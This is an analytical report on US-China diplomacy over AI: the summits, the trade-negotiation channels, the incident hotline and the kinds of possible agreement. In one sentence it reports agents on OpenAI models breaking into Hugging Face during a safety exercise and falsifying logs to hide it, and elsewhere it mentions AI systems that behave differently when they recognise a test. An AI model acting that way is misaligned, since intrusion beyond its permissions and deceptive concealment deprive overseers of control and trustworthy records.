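# US-China negotiation on frontier technology: leaders, officials and the prospects for AI agreements

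## What would an AI agreement between the United States and China be?

The United States and China are the two leading builders of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments are now negotiating over it. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings led to a dialogue on AI, a communication line for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents, and a spoken understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. None of these is a treaty, and the governments have published few of the terms.

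An AI agreement, in the broad sense, is any understanding in which the two governments make commitments about how their countries build, use or report on AI. It can range from a single sentence that both leaders endorse to a treaty with inspectors.

### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images and computer code. Frontier AI is the most capable part of that class at a given time. A system can perform many tasks and still fall short of the frontier if its contemporaries are more capable, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group, also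 defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing used to develop it. This kind of definition suits researchers but is awkward for treaty drafters, because a text that names today's frontier systems will soon cover only older ones.

Companies train these systems using software that repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical settings in a model, based on enormous amounts of data. Training requires huge numbers of specialised chips running in parallel. Chips also matter after training because newer models use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues link this to large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

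Chips are also the easiest part of frontier AI to stop at a border. Washington does this through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. The most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, from the American chip designer Nvidia, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese organisations had been renting in data centres overseas. It is hard to judge how much leverage the chips still give Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 as China builds its own chips, though he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

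Both governments see AI as a source of power. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after Shenzhen (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. He was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. His Secretary of War had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The economic case also has strong defenders in China. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, told a Hong Kong forum that development matters more than anything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in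 yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

### Two negotiations at one table

When American and Chinese officials sit down together they are usually conducting two negotiations, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Access bargaining is about who may buy what, and at what price. The deal reached in South Korea in autumn 2025 is an example. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to suspend its new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It would also issue general licences for gallium, germanium and other critical minerals, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspend for one year a rule extending export controls to affiliates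 of listed companies. Most of these commitments have a number or a date, and soybean deliveries can be checked without inspectors. If one government defaults, the other can restore its tariffs or controls, and that threat is the main means of enforcement.

Danger bargaining is about harms that neither government wants, such as accidents, loss of control (an AI system acting in ways its operators cannot stop), misuse by criminals or terrorists, and military use that starts or widens a war. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human help) and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The danger is already real. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents running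 on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

When governments bargain over shared dangers, they trade information. A government that warns of an accident admits that it had one and may reveal how it detected it. Retaliation works badly in this kind of bargaining. If Beijing stopped sending warnings about runaway agents because Washington had tightened its chip rules, it would probably stop receiving American ones, and both countries would be less safe.

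The same officials handle both AI and trade. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the idea of an AI alert system came up when Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI exchanges took place during consultations on economic and trade issues. Days later, the summit in Washington produced an eight-point package that included both the AI dialogue and a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

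Asked how the United States could both race China and restrain military AI with it, Bessent answered that these were "two very different" things, and that a rule about humans in military operations had nothing to do with competition. He has a fair point about that rule, since a country can keep a human in the decision and still try to build the better system. But competition and restraint cannot be separated when the subject is the speed of AI development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes conversations in Washington in which several people argued for stricter export controls so that the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down comfortably. On that view, safety depends on export controls. Beijing resents such controls, and two Chinese ministries objected to the November chip rules. Nobody Qian spoke to could say clearly how large a lead would be enough,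 so it is doubtful that the promised slowdown would ever follow.

Negotiators can also deliberately make a concession on one subject depend on a concession on the other, which is called issue linkage. For example, they could trade access to more chips for safety commitments. Linkage gives each government more to trade, but a later dispute about chips could undermine any safety commitment.

### From a shared statement to a verified limit

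Danger bargaining can lead to very different kinds of agreement. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they require of a government.

| Kind of agreement | Example | What each government discloses | How the other checks | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 on AI risks | Nothing beyond its opinion | No checking | A published text that binds nobody |
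| Notification arrangement | The US-China incident channel of September 2026 | Facts about particular incidents | With difficulty: silence may mean no incident or no report | A written procedure, plus a duty on companies at home to report |
| Exchange of technical practice | Comparing ways to test models before release | Methods, perhaps results | Experts can try the methods themselves | A working arrangement between agencies or institutes |
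| Rule of conduct | Human involvement in major military decisions | Definitions and some military doctrine | Mostly after the event, if at all | A written text, plus orders to the armed forces |
| Verified limit on development | A ban on training above a set amount of computing | Where chips are and what they are doing | Monitoring and inspection | A treaty or similar text, plus domestic law that binds companies |

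The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. Its signatories recognised that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Governments give up almost nothing by signing such a text, but once they have signed, later negotiators need not begin by arguing about whether the problem exists.

A notification arrangement looks only slightly more ambitious, and most of the extra work would be domestic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its leading AI developers tell it about serious accidents. After that, the two would need to settle how grave an accident must be before one warns the other, and probably put technical specialists on the job. The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents to the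 government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could be as limited as a seminar on general principles, which would reveal nothing sensitive and could easily come before a hotline. Sharing a detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be more sensitive, because the test itself shows what useful help would look like. But the recipient could run the test to see whether it works, which is an advantage over an incident warning.

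The gap between an agreement's subject and its formal status is widest for the rule of conduct. Bessent announced on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone's choice of route, while the second might cover little more than the opening of an attack. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the Chinese readout (a government's own account of a meeting), in which Xi wanted AI to always remain under human control, with no mention of the military. The understanding is a rule of conduct by subject, but it is weaker in form than the Bletchley Declaration, which has a written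 text.

The most far-reaching agreement would limit AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft, which would ban training above a threshold, monitor the production and use of chips, and restrict some research. The plan does not assume that governments will go straight to these limits. An earlier stage consists of transparency and communication, so that a rival does not mistake rapid AI progress for preparation for an attack. Each modest agreement is meant to prepare for the next, but two governments could just as well keep a hotline for decades and never go further.

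A verified limit also need not burden both countries equally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company has built a system that can automate almost all remote work, the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to monitoring that falls mostly on the United States, because most of the computing is there. The reasoning is sound, but it would be very hard to persuade an administration whose stated aim is to stay ahead to accept such terms. Gao also opposed slowing development in general, while Gong Ke, another Chinese expert at the Hong Kong forum, favoured safety standards and mandatory incident reports on the model of civil aviation.

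### Leaders and officials

In bureaucratic negotiation, ministries draft and clear the terms before leaders approve them, while in leader-driven diplomacy, heads of state set the terms and officials carry them out. Real negotiations fall somewhere between the two.

Suppose a proposed agreement required each government to warn the other within 48 hours of learning that an AI agent from its own territory had broken into a computer network in the other country.

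Under bureaucratic negotiation, someone at the State Department drafts a page and sends it to other agencies. The Commerce Department asks whether companies would have to give up trade secrets. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies ask whether "AI agent" includes their own tools, and whether a 48-hour deadline would reveal to China how quickly they detect a break-in. Lawyers point out that the government cannot pass on what companies never tell it. In Beijing the draft goes to the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the science ministry, which share oversight of AI, and then presumably to the security services. After a year, the 48-hour deadline may have become "as appropriate", with an exemption for national security, or there may be no text at all. If there is a text, the offices that must carry it out have at least read it and know what they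 have to do.

Under leader-driven diplomacy, the American president can raise the idea over lunch and, if his counterpart likes it, the two can announce it that evening, before any agency has had the chance to block it. Officials start finding out the next morning what their leaders agreed. They may find that the American readout sets a 48-hour deadline while the Chinese one uses the word "timely", that neither leader mentioned military tools, and that companies still have no duty to report. A president who keeps asking about the matter can force his agencies to settle these questions within weeks. If he loses interest, the questions stay unsettled and the two countries have only an announcement.

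Both leaders and officials shaped the real incident channel. Bessent and He discussed it before the summit, and the two governments announced it as a result of the summit. A week later, Washington was still preparing to propose a notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University described a similar division of labour in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), saying that the presidents had reached consensus on a range of issues and that working teams should now put it into practice. Officials also continue to make their own policy. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the latest chip restrictions, were beside Trump in Shenzhen when he called Xi his friend, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump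 as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Moving decisions up to the leaders could make AI agreements more likely, better or more lasting, but evidence for one of these effects is often weak evidence for the others. Agreements are more likely if the leaders reach some that their officials alone would not have reached. They are better if they address a real danger, both governments understand the terms in the same way, and there is some way to tell whether each complies. They are more lasting if both governments still keep them after a dispute over chips, after the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, or under another president. The lunchtime version of the warning rule does well on the first test and badly on the second, and it is too early to judge the third. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has two years left in office.

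## Through which channels do the two governments negotiate on technology?

Three years ago, American officials could raise technology problems with Beijing through the White House, the Treasury or the Commerce Department. Most of these discussions now go through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who meet every few weeks or months to discuss trade and, since September 2026, AI. The change took about a year and a half, and nobody seems to have planned it with AI in mind.

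### Separate channels for separate subjects

The oldest arrangement is the science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979, weeks after their countries opened diplomatic relations. It gave government agencies and laboratories a legal basis for joint research, and the two governments renewed it roughly every five years. It lapsed in August 2024, amid complaints in Congress that it was helping China catch up. The governments renewed it that December but limited it to basic research between government bodies, excluding critical and emerging technologies. Those technologies include AI, so the AI talks cannot take place under this agreement, the only standing one the two governments have made for technology.

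The two governments used to discuss economic disputes at a large annual meeting, which under Barack Obama was called the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The secretaries of state and the treasury met their Chinese counterparts there, along with officials from much of both bureaucracies, and almost every agency could raise its concerns. Critics in Washington thought it produced long lists of outcomes but little change in Chinese policy. Trump abandoned it in his first term, according to The Straits Times' *US, China mull ‘board of trade’ to manage bilateral economy ties*.

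The Biden administration gradually rebuilt contact in 2023, after a Chinese balloon over US territory had nearly halted high-level talks. The most senior channel was between National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi, the Communist Party's top foreign-policy official. They met in Vienna that May and later in Malta, Bangkok and Beijing, usually for many hours and with little press. Sullivan could speak for the president and Wang for the Party leadership, so they could discuss ideas that neither bureaucracy had cleared. Their 2023 talks prepared for the November summit in California, where Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI.

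Lower-level officials handled more technical business. In September 2023, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and He Lifeng set up an economic and a financial working group, both reporting to them. A month earlier, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had agreed with the Chinese Commerce Ministry to exchange information about how the United States enforces its export controls. She deliberately kept this exchange narrow. American officials would explain the rules so that Beijing did not misread them. Chinese officials could complain about a chip rule but could not bargain for its removal, because Raimondo refused to negotiate over national security.

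This arrangement kept bargaining over access separate from talks about safety, at least formally. It also meant that nobody below the president could trade a concession on chips for one on safety.

### How the trade talks took over

By spring 2025 the two governments had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) presented the result as the first joint US-China statement on trade in many years. The joint statement also set up a standing channel for further talks, led by He for China and by Bessent and Greer for the United States.

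Seven more rounds followed: London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur in 2025, then Paris, Seoul, and finally New York and Washington in 2026. The talks soon widened beyond tariffs. Trump and Xi spoke by telephone before the London round in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined the American team for that round, which dealt with Chinese licences for rare earths and American controls on chip-design software. Jain reported in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Says China Has ‘Singular Opportunity’* that, hours after the deal, Bessent told a House committee he believed China would honour it, but did not disclose its exact terms. In Madrid the negotiators moved on to the ownership of TikTok.

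That autumn, Washington extended its export controls to affiliates of listed companies, and Beijing announced a large expansion of its controls on rare earths. Greer called the Chinese move a "global supply-chain power grab", but he and Bessent also said that Washington did not want to escalate, according to The Standard. The negotiators worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Trump and Xi approved them in Busan, South Korea, four days later. Washington agreed to pause the affiliates rule in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth controls, although Raimondo's officials had refused to bargain over export controls two years earlier.

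The Busan truce was to last until November 2026, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). At their eighth round, in September 2026, the negotiators extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Bessent announced the extension on 23 September, before Beijing had officially confirmed it, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). The next day, the Chinese Commerce Ministry spoke of extending "the joint arrangement of the Kuala Lumpur economic and trade consultation" but gave no date, in the version published in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Americans tend to name the truce after Busan, where the leaders met, while Chinese officials tend to name it after Kuala Lumpur, where the negotiators wrote it.

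### How AI joined the agenda

Fudan University (2026) credits the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026 with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two governments. The first sign that the trade negotiators would take up AI came on 16 September, when Curi and Caputo (2026) reported that Bessent was willing to discuss its shared risks at that weekend's talks. Bessent and He Lifeng did so in New York on 20 September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", but diplomats from the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

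Trump sounded unenthusiastic on the morning of 24 September when, WVIA reported, he wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the guardrail. By the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had nevertheless announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. However, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States had begun the dialogue at Trump's direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

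Both accounts could be true if Trump gave Bessent general permission and Bessent worked out the details. But Bessent raised the subject publicly before the delegations discussed it, and the presidents announced it last. That looks more like a Treasury initiative that Trump accepted than an order from him. This is only a guess, since what Trump told Bessent in private could show the opposite.

Responsibility for the AI Dialogue on the Chinese side is also less settled than the Commerce Ministry's wording suggests. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official list of the September summit's results, puts the trade consultations fifth and the AI Dialogue seventh, with no link between them. Beijing could therefore move the AI talks to another ministry without contradicting what the leaders agreed.

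### Who can decide what

Six official channels now bear on technology.

| Channel | People | Remit | Rhythm | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings and calls | Trump and Xi | Anything | Three meetings in 2026 by November, with another due in Miami in December | The last word between governments, though many promises still need legal steps at home |
| Economic and trade consultations | Bessent and Greer; He Lifeng and Vice-Minister of Commerce Li Chenggang | Tariffs, critical minerals, farm goods, investment, and AI since September 2026 | Every few weeks or months, with video calls in between | Draft packages that the leaders then endorse |
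| Boards of Trade and Investment | On trade, officials from Greer's office, the Treasury and the Chinese Commerce Ministry | Non-sensitive goods; obstacles to investment | The Board of Trade first met on 13 November 2026 | Recommend and discuss |
| Foreign ministries | Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Foreign Minister Wang Yi | The relationship as a whole, including Taiwan and leaders' visits | Busiest around summits | Settle political wording; cannot change tariffs |
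| Militaries | Defence officials and commanders | Preventing and handling crises | Depends on a memorandum that they have yet to conclude | Set procedures for their own forces |
| Commerce Department and Chinese Commerce Ministry | Licensing and enforcement officials | Export controls | No fixed public schedule; much of the contact is protest | Issue, license or suspend their own controls, subject to orders from above |

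The pace of talks at every other level depends on when the leaders meet. In November 2025 Bessent said Trump and Xi might meet as many as four times the following year, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). He was nearly right about the number, but Trump's trip to Beijing, which Bessent had placed in April and the White House then scheduled for late March, took place in mid-May. A summit gives officials a deadline that helps them focus, but the deadline can move by weeks for reasons unrelated to their subject.

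He Lifeng's delegation also controls more of its own government's policy tools than Bessent's does. The Chinese Commerce Ministry supplies negotiators such as Li and issues China's rare-earth controls. In Washington, the Commerce Department issues the chip rules, but the Treasury and the Trade Representative lead the talks. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent indicated that he was unaware of a reported deal for Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent says US, China discussing ‘board of investment’*. Perhaps he was being discreet, but if not, the head of the American team did not know about the chip sale that the Chinese negotiators probably cared about most.

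Rubio and Wang could in principle revive the Sullivan-Wang channel, because Trump gave Rubio the national security adviser's duties in May 2025 in addition to his job as secretary of state. On technology, however, they have mostly played a supporting role. After the May summit, Wang explained the trade results to the press and left the details to others.

The militaries are less involved in the AI talks than one would expect, given that one of the leaders' AI understandings concerns military decisions. In a closing paragraph outside the eight numbered items, Xinhua's list of September results says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The White House list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), does not include the memorandum but says Trump argued for arms control talks among the United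 States, Russia and China. A crisis memorandum would be useful if an automated weapon misfired near Taiwan, but the Chinese text does not link it to AI.

The two Boards are the newest bodies and have little to do with frontier technology. The Board of Trade deals only with non-sensitive goods, which rules out advanced chips. Its American list includes microwave ovens, electric irons, Christmas decorations and toys, while the Chinese list is mainly farm products such as corn, beef and dairy, according to UA.News' *US and China hold first meeting of Trade Council*.

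In May, Bessent wanted the Board of Investment to "pre-game" Chinese investments in harmless industries so that they never reached the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the national security panel that he chairs. Semafor's *Wall Street awaits word on ‘Board of Investment’* noted that Greer had said a month earlier that the Board "isn't about CFIUS" and was only a place for governments to talk. The Board's role matters because Chinese investment in the United States fell from $56 billion in 2016 to less than $4 billion in 2025. The September fact sheet seems to adopt Greer's more modest version, since it gives the Board the mission of discussing investment opportunities and impediments and does not mention faster approval.

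### How the Board of Trade travelled up and down

The Board of Trade is better documented publicly than any AI decision, and its development shows how the negotiating channels work when officials have time to use them.

The idea for the Boards began with the negotiators. At the end of the Paris round on 16 March 2026, Greer told reporters that the two delegations had discussed "what we might call a US-China Board of Trade", which would formalise what each country should buy from the other. Li more cautiously said they had discussed a working group to examine ways of promoting trade and investment. Greer and Bessent then had a proposal to take to Trump, and Li and He Lifeng had one to take to Xi. Outsiders can see much less of how the proposal moved up on the Chinese side, but Xi had evidently approved it by mid-May, when he and Trump agreed in Beijing to set up both Boards. The White House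 (2026) called them the cornerstone of a historic agreement.

The trade and investment Boards were still largely undefined. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the leaders had offered few details of how the Boards would differ from existing trade dialogues. Wang Yi acknowledged that working-level teams still had to discuss the details, according to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026).

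So the two governments again passed the decision to a lower level. By July the Chinese Commerce Ministry was asking companies, business associations, local governments and the associations of American-funded firms in China which tariffs to cut. The US government was inviting public comments on the Board and the cuts, Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026) reported. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, appealed to American business more directly. *China's US envoy calls for 10-fold rise in tariff-free trade* (Seth, 2026) reported that at a gala in June he called for a ten-fold rise in tariff-free trade under the Board and said that many American business friends shared his view of its direction. The figure under discussion was $30 billion of goods in each direction, and it had not changed by September.

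The negotiators settled the working rules and the lists of goods at the eighth round. Trump and Xi endorsed the result within days and, according to Xinhua, gave instructions to implement it. The Board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews.

Eight months after Paris, however, the tariffs had not changed. More than 90% of the listed goods are to return to the ordinary tariff rate once each country completes its legal procedures, according to Fakti's *US and China discuss tariffs ahead of Trump–Xi meeting* (2026). The American procedures have become harder since the Supreme Court ruled Trump's emergency tariffs illegal, which left his officials to rebuild them under other laws. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the Board, which had met once by then, had already brought "greater balance to a very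 lopsided relationship".

The AI incident channel moved much faster, with the leaders announcing it only about ten days after Bessent first hinted at it publicly. There was no public consultation, and no working rules were published. The channel is at roughly the stage the Board of Trade had reached in May, when the board had the leaders' approval and little else.

### Unofficial contacts

Non-officials also talk about AI, and have done so for longer than officials. Participants in Track 2 talks are all private citizens, at least formally, while Track 1.5 talks include both officials and non-officials. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At their Beijing meeting in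 March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

It is hard to show that ideas from such meetings reach official negotiations. The best example I know of is from October 2023, when Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison published an essay urging Biden and Xi to discuss AI at their coming summit. The presidents did so a month later. Kissinger had unusual access to both governments and had met Xi in Beijing that July, so his influence is plausible, but Sullivan's staff were also thinking about AI and might have put it on the agenda without him.

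A newer example is weaker. At a Brookings event on 6 October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on how to test AI systems, including systems that behave differently once they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Five weeks later, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. The timing alone does not show that he took the idea from the event, because testing is an obvious thing to propose and American AI companies had been working on it for years.

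Ideas probably pass between academics and officials more often through people than through papers. James Andrew Lewis, who spoke at the same event, has taken part in negotiations with China. Someone like him can tell academics what an official would refuse to sign, and tell officials which Chinese experts Beijing listens to. Kyle Chan of Brookings did not think unofficial talks could replace official ones. He said that "buy-in from Beijing" mattered a lot, because Chinese participants need to know that their leaders want the conversation.

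China also has its own channel through the Communist Party. On 12 November 2026, a week before the Shenzhen meeting, Liu Haixing, head of the Party's International Department, hosted Americans from political parties, business and the strategic community for a political dialogue in Beijing. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) reports friendly remarks about stability but no discussion of AI. Such meetings let Beijing reach Americans who may have influence after Trump leaves office.

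Of all the outsiders, company chiefs have the best access. Elon Musk, Tim Cook, Jeff Bezos, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were on the guest list for the state dinner in September. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huang was also at the Beijing summit in May. These executives know more about frontier AI and its chips than anyone in either delegation and can speak to Trump directly, but they also have products to sell. A dinner invitation is weak evidence of influence over the terms, and the September results included nothing that a chip company would have made its top priority.

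Contacts of this kind can also end suddenly. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before the leaders met in Shenzhen, after a press report that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe any secrets were compromised. Other executives will now think harder about whom they meet in China, whether or not the report is true.

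### AI talks run by trade negotiators

The main argument for keeping AI talks with finance and trade officials is their access to the two leaders, though they are an odd choice for a subject that includes runaway software and autonomous weapons. In September the delegations discussed AI on a Sunday, and their leaders had approved a dialogue by the end of the same week. Few technical agencies could get approval that fast. Bessent travels with Trump, and He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo, the Party's ruling circle, so each can find out fairly quickly what his leader would accept. Chan made a similar point about China when he said talks need a "green light from the top" before they start.

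The trade talks have also continued through serious disputes. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks, and it agreed to restore the military contacts only in November 2023. Cutting them did China little harm that voters or companies would notice, whereas breaking off the trade talks would hurt exporters in both countries within weeks. Trade negotiators still met in October 2025, during the two governments' worst dispute over rare earths. An AI dialogue held within the trade talks is therefore somewhat less likely to be cancelled than a separate one.

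Trade officials' lack of technical expertise is a more serious concern than it looks. They can quickly learn what a hotline is for, but working out how to build a test environment that contains a powerful model, one of the subjects Sheehan proposed, takes engineers who have tried it. Bessent and He could bring in experts from the US government's model-testing centre, which is in the Commerce Department, and from the several Chinese ministries and institutes that have them. Military questions would be harder for them to handle. Bessent announced the leaders' understanding on human control of military AI, but neither official can give orders to the armed forces, and the militaries are negotiating their own memorandum separately.

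Lewis, by contrast, does not think arms control is a suitable model for AI at this stage, because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would start with standards, principles and guidelines. If he is right, the absence of engineers from the talks is a bigger problem for now than the absence of generals.

A trade dispute could also disrupt the AI talks. Beijing already ties issues together in the trade negotiations. It has called the tariff cuts a prerequisite for buying more American farm goods, according to UA.News' *China and US discuss tariff cuts and agricultural trade*. China's purchases of those goods, excluding soybeans, may fall to a seven-year low in 2026 despite a promise to buy $17 billion worth a year. Other disputes also take up time in the talks. Bessent used the same weekend of talks in September to bring up US sanctions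 on Chinese entities that finance Iran. In a call reported on 2 August, which was meant to help prepare the Washington summit, the Chinese side voiced "serious concern" over new American trade curbs, according to The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026).

So far the AI talks have survived this. Washington's November chip rules were a direct provocation, and Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later, Beijing called for closer coordination on AI safety and left out the chip rules, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* observed. That is encouraging, but both leaders wanted a pleasant summit that week. The talks would face a harder test if the truce lapsed on 10 January with no meeting planned.

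On balance, the trade track is a good place to get an AI agreement approved but a poor place to run one. The two jobs can be separated. The Board of Trade passed its most detailed work to an agricultural group whose members can argue about meat inspection without involving a vice-premier. An AI group of engineers and military officers could report to Bessent and He in the same way, and keep meeting during tariff disputes. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that regular meetings between the presidents are worthwhile if they leave behind institutions that can settle most disputes without them. Farm trade now has such an institution, but neither government's list of the September results includes one for AI.

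## What have the AI talks produced since 2023?

The American and Chinese governments have made few commitments to each other about AI, and the table lists them all. It covers six meetings, three under Joe Biden and three under Donald Trump.

| Meeting | Commitment on AI | Written or spoken | Who prepared it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, 15 November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI risks | Written, in each government's readout | Sullivan, Wang Yi and their staffs | One round of talks, six months later |
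| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | To keep in touch | Written, in separate readouts | White House and State Department officials; the Chinese Foreign Ministry | No second round |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in both readouts | National security and foreign ministry officials | No known talks on putting it into practice |
| Beijing, mid-May 2026 | A push towards government talks, with no known wording | Probably spoken | Unclear | Trade negotiators took up AI in September |
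| Washington, 24-25 September 2026 | An AI dialogue, to meet again by November, and a channel for AI incidents | Written, in two nearly matching texts | Bessent and He Lifeng | No confirmed meeting by early December |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Spoken | Unclear, though Bessent had trailed the theme | No published rules |

### Woodside and Geneva: a promise to talk

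When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks", according to the White House readout. Beijing listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. Neither government gave a date or an agenda for the talks, or named the officials who would attend. The leaders did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported a few days before the meeting that they were about to do so.

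AI was a minor item that day. Biden mainly wanted to restore military contacts and get Chinese help against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Once he had those, follow-up on the AI sentence fell to the officials who had prepared the summit. Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in January 2024 and aimed to hold the talks in the spring. In late April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that the talks would take place within weeks.

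The delegations finally met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, led the Americans together with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese delegation came from most of the agencies that oversee AI, but its leader, Yang Tao, was a specialist on America who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

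The two sides also wanted to discuss different things. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they expected no joint statement and would not negotiate over export controls. They wanted to explain how they saw the risks of advanced AI, hear how Chinese officials saw them, and complain about Chinese misuse of the technology. Yang's delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Afterwards, both governments called the talks constructive, but neither announced a date for another round.

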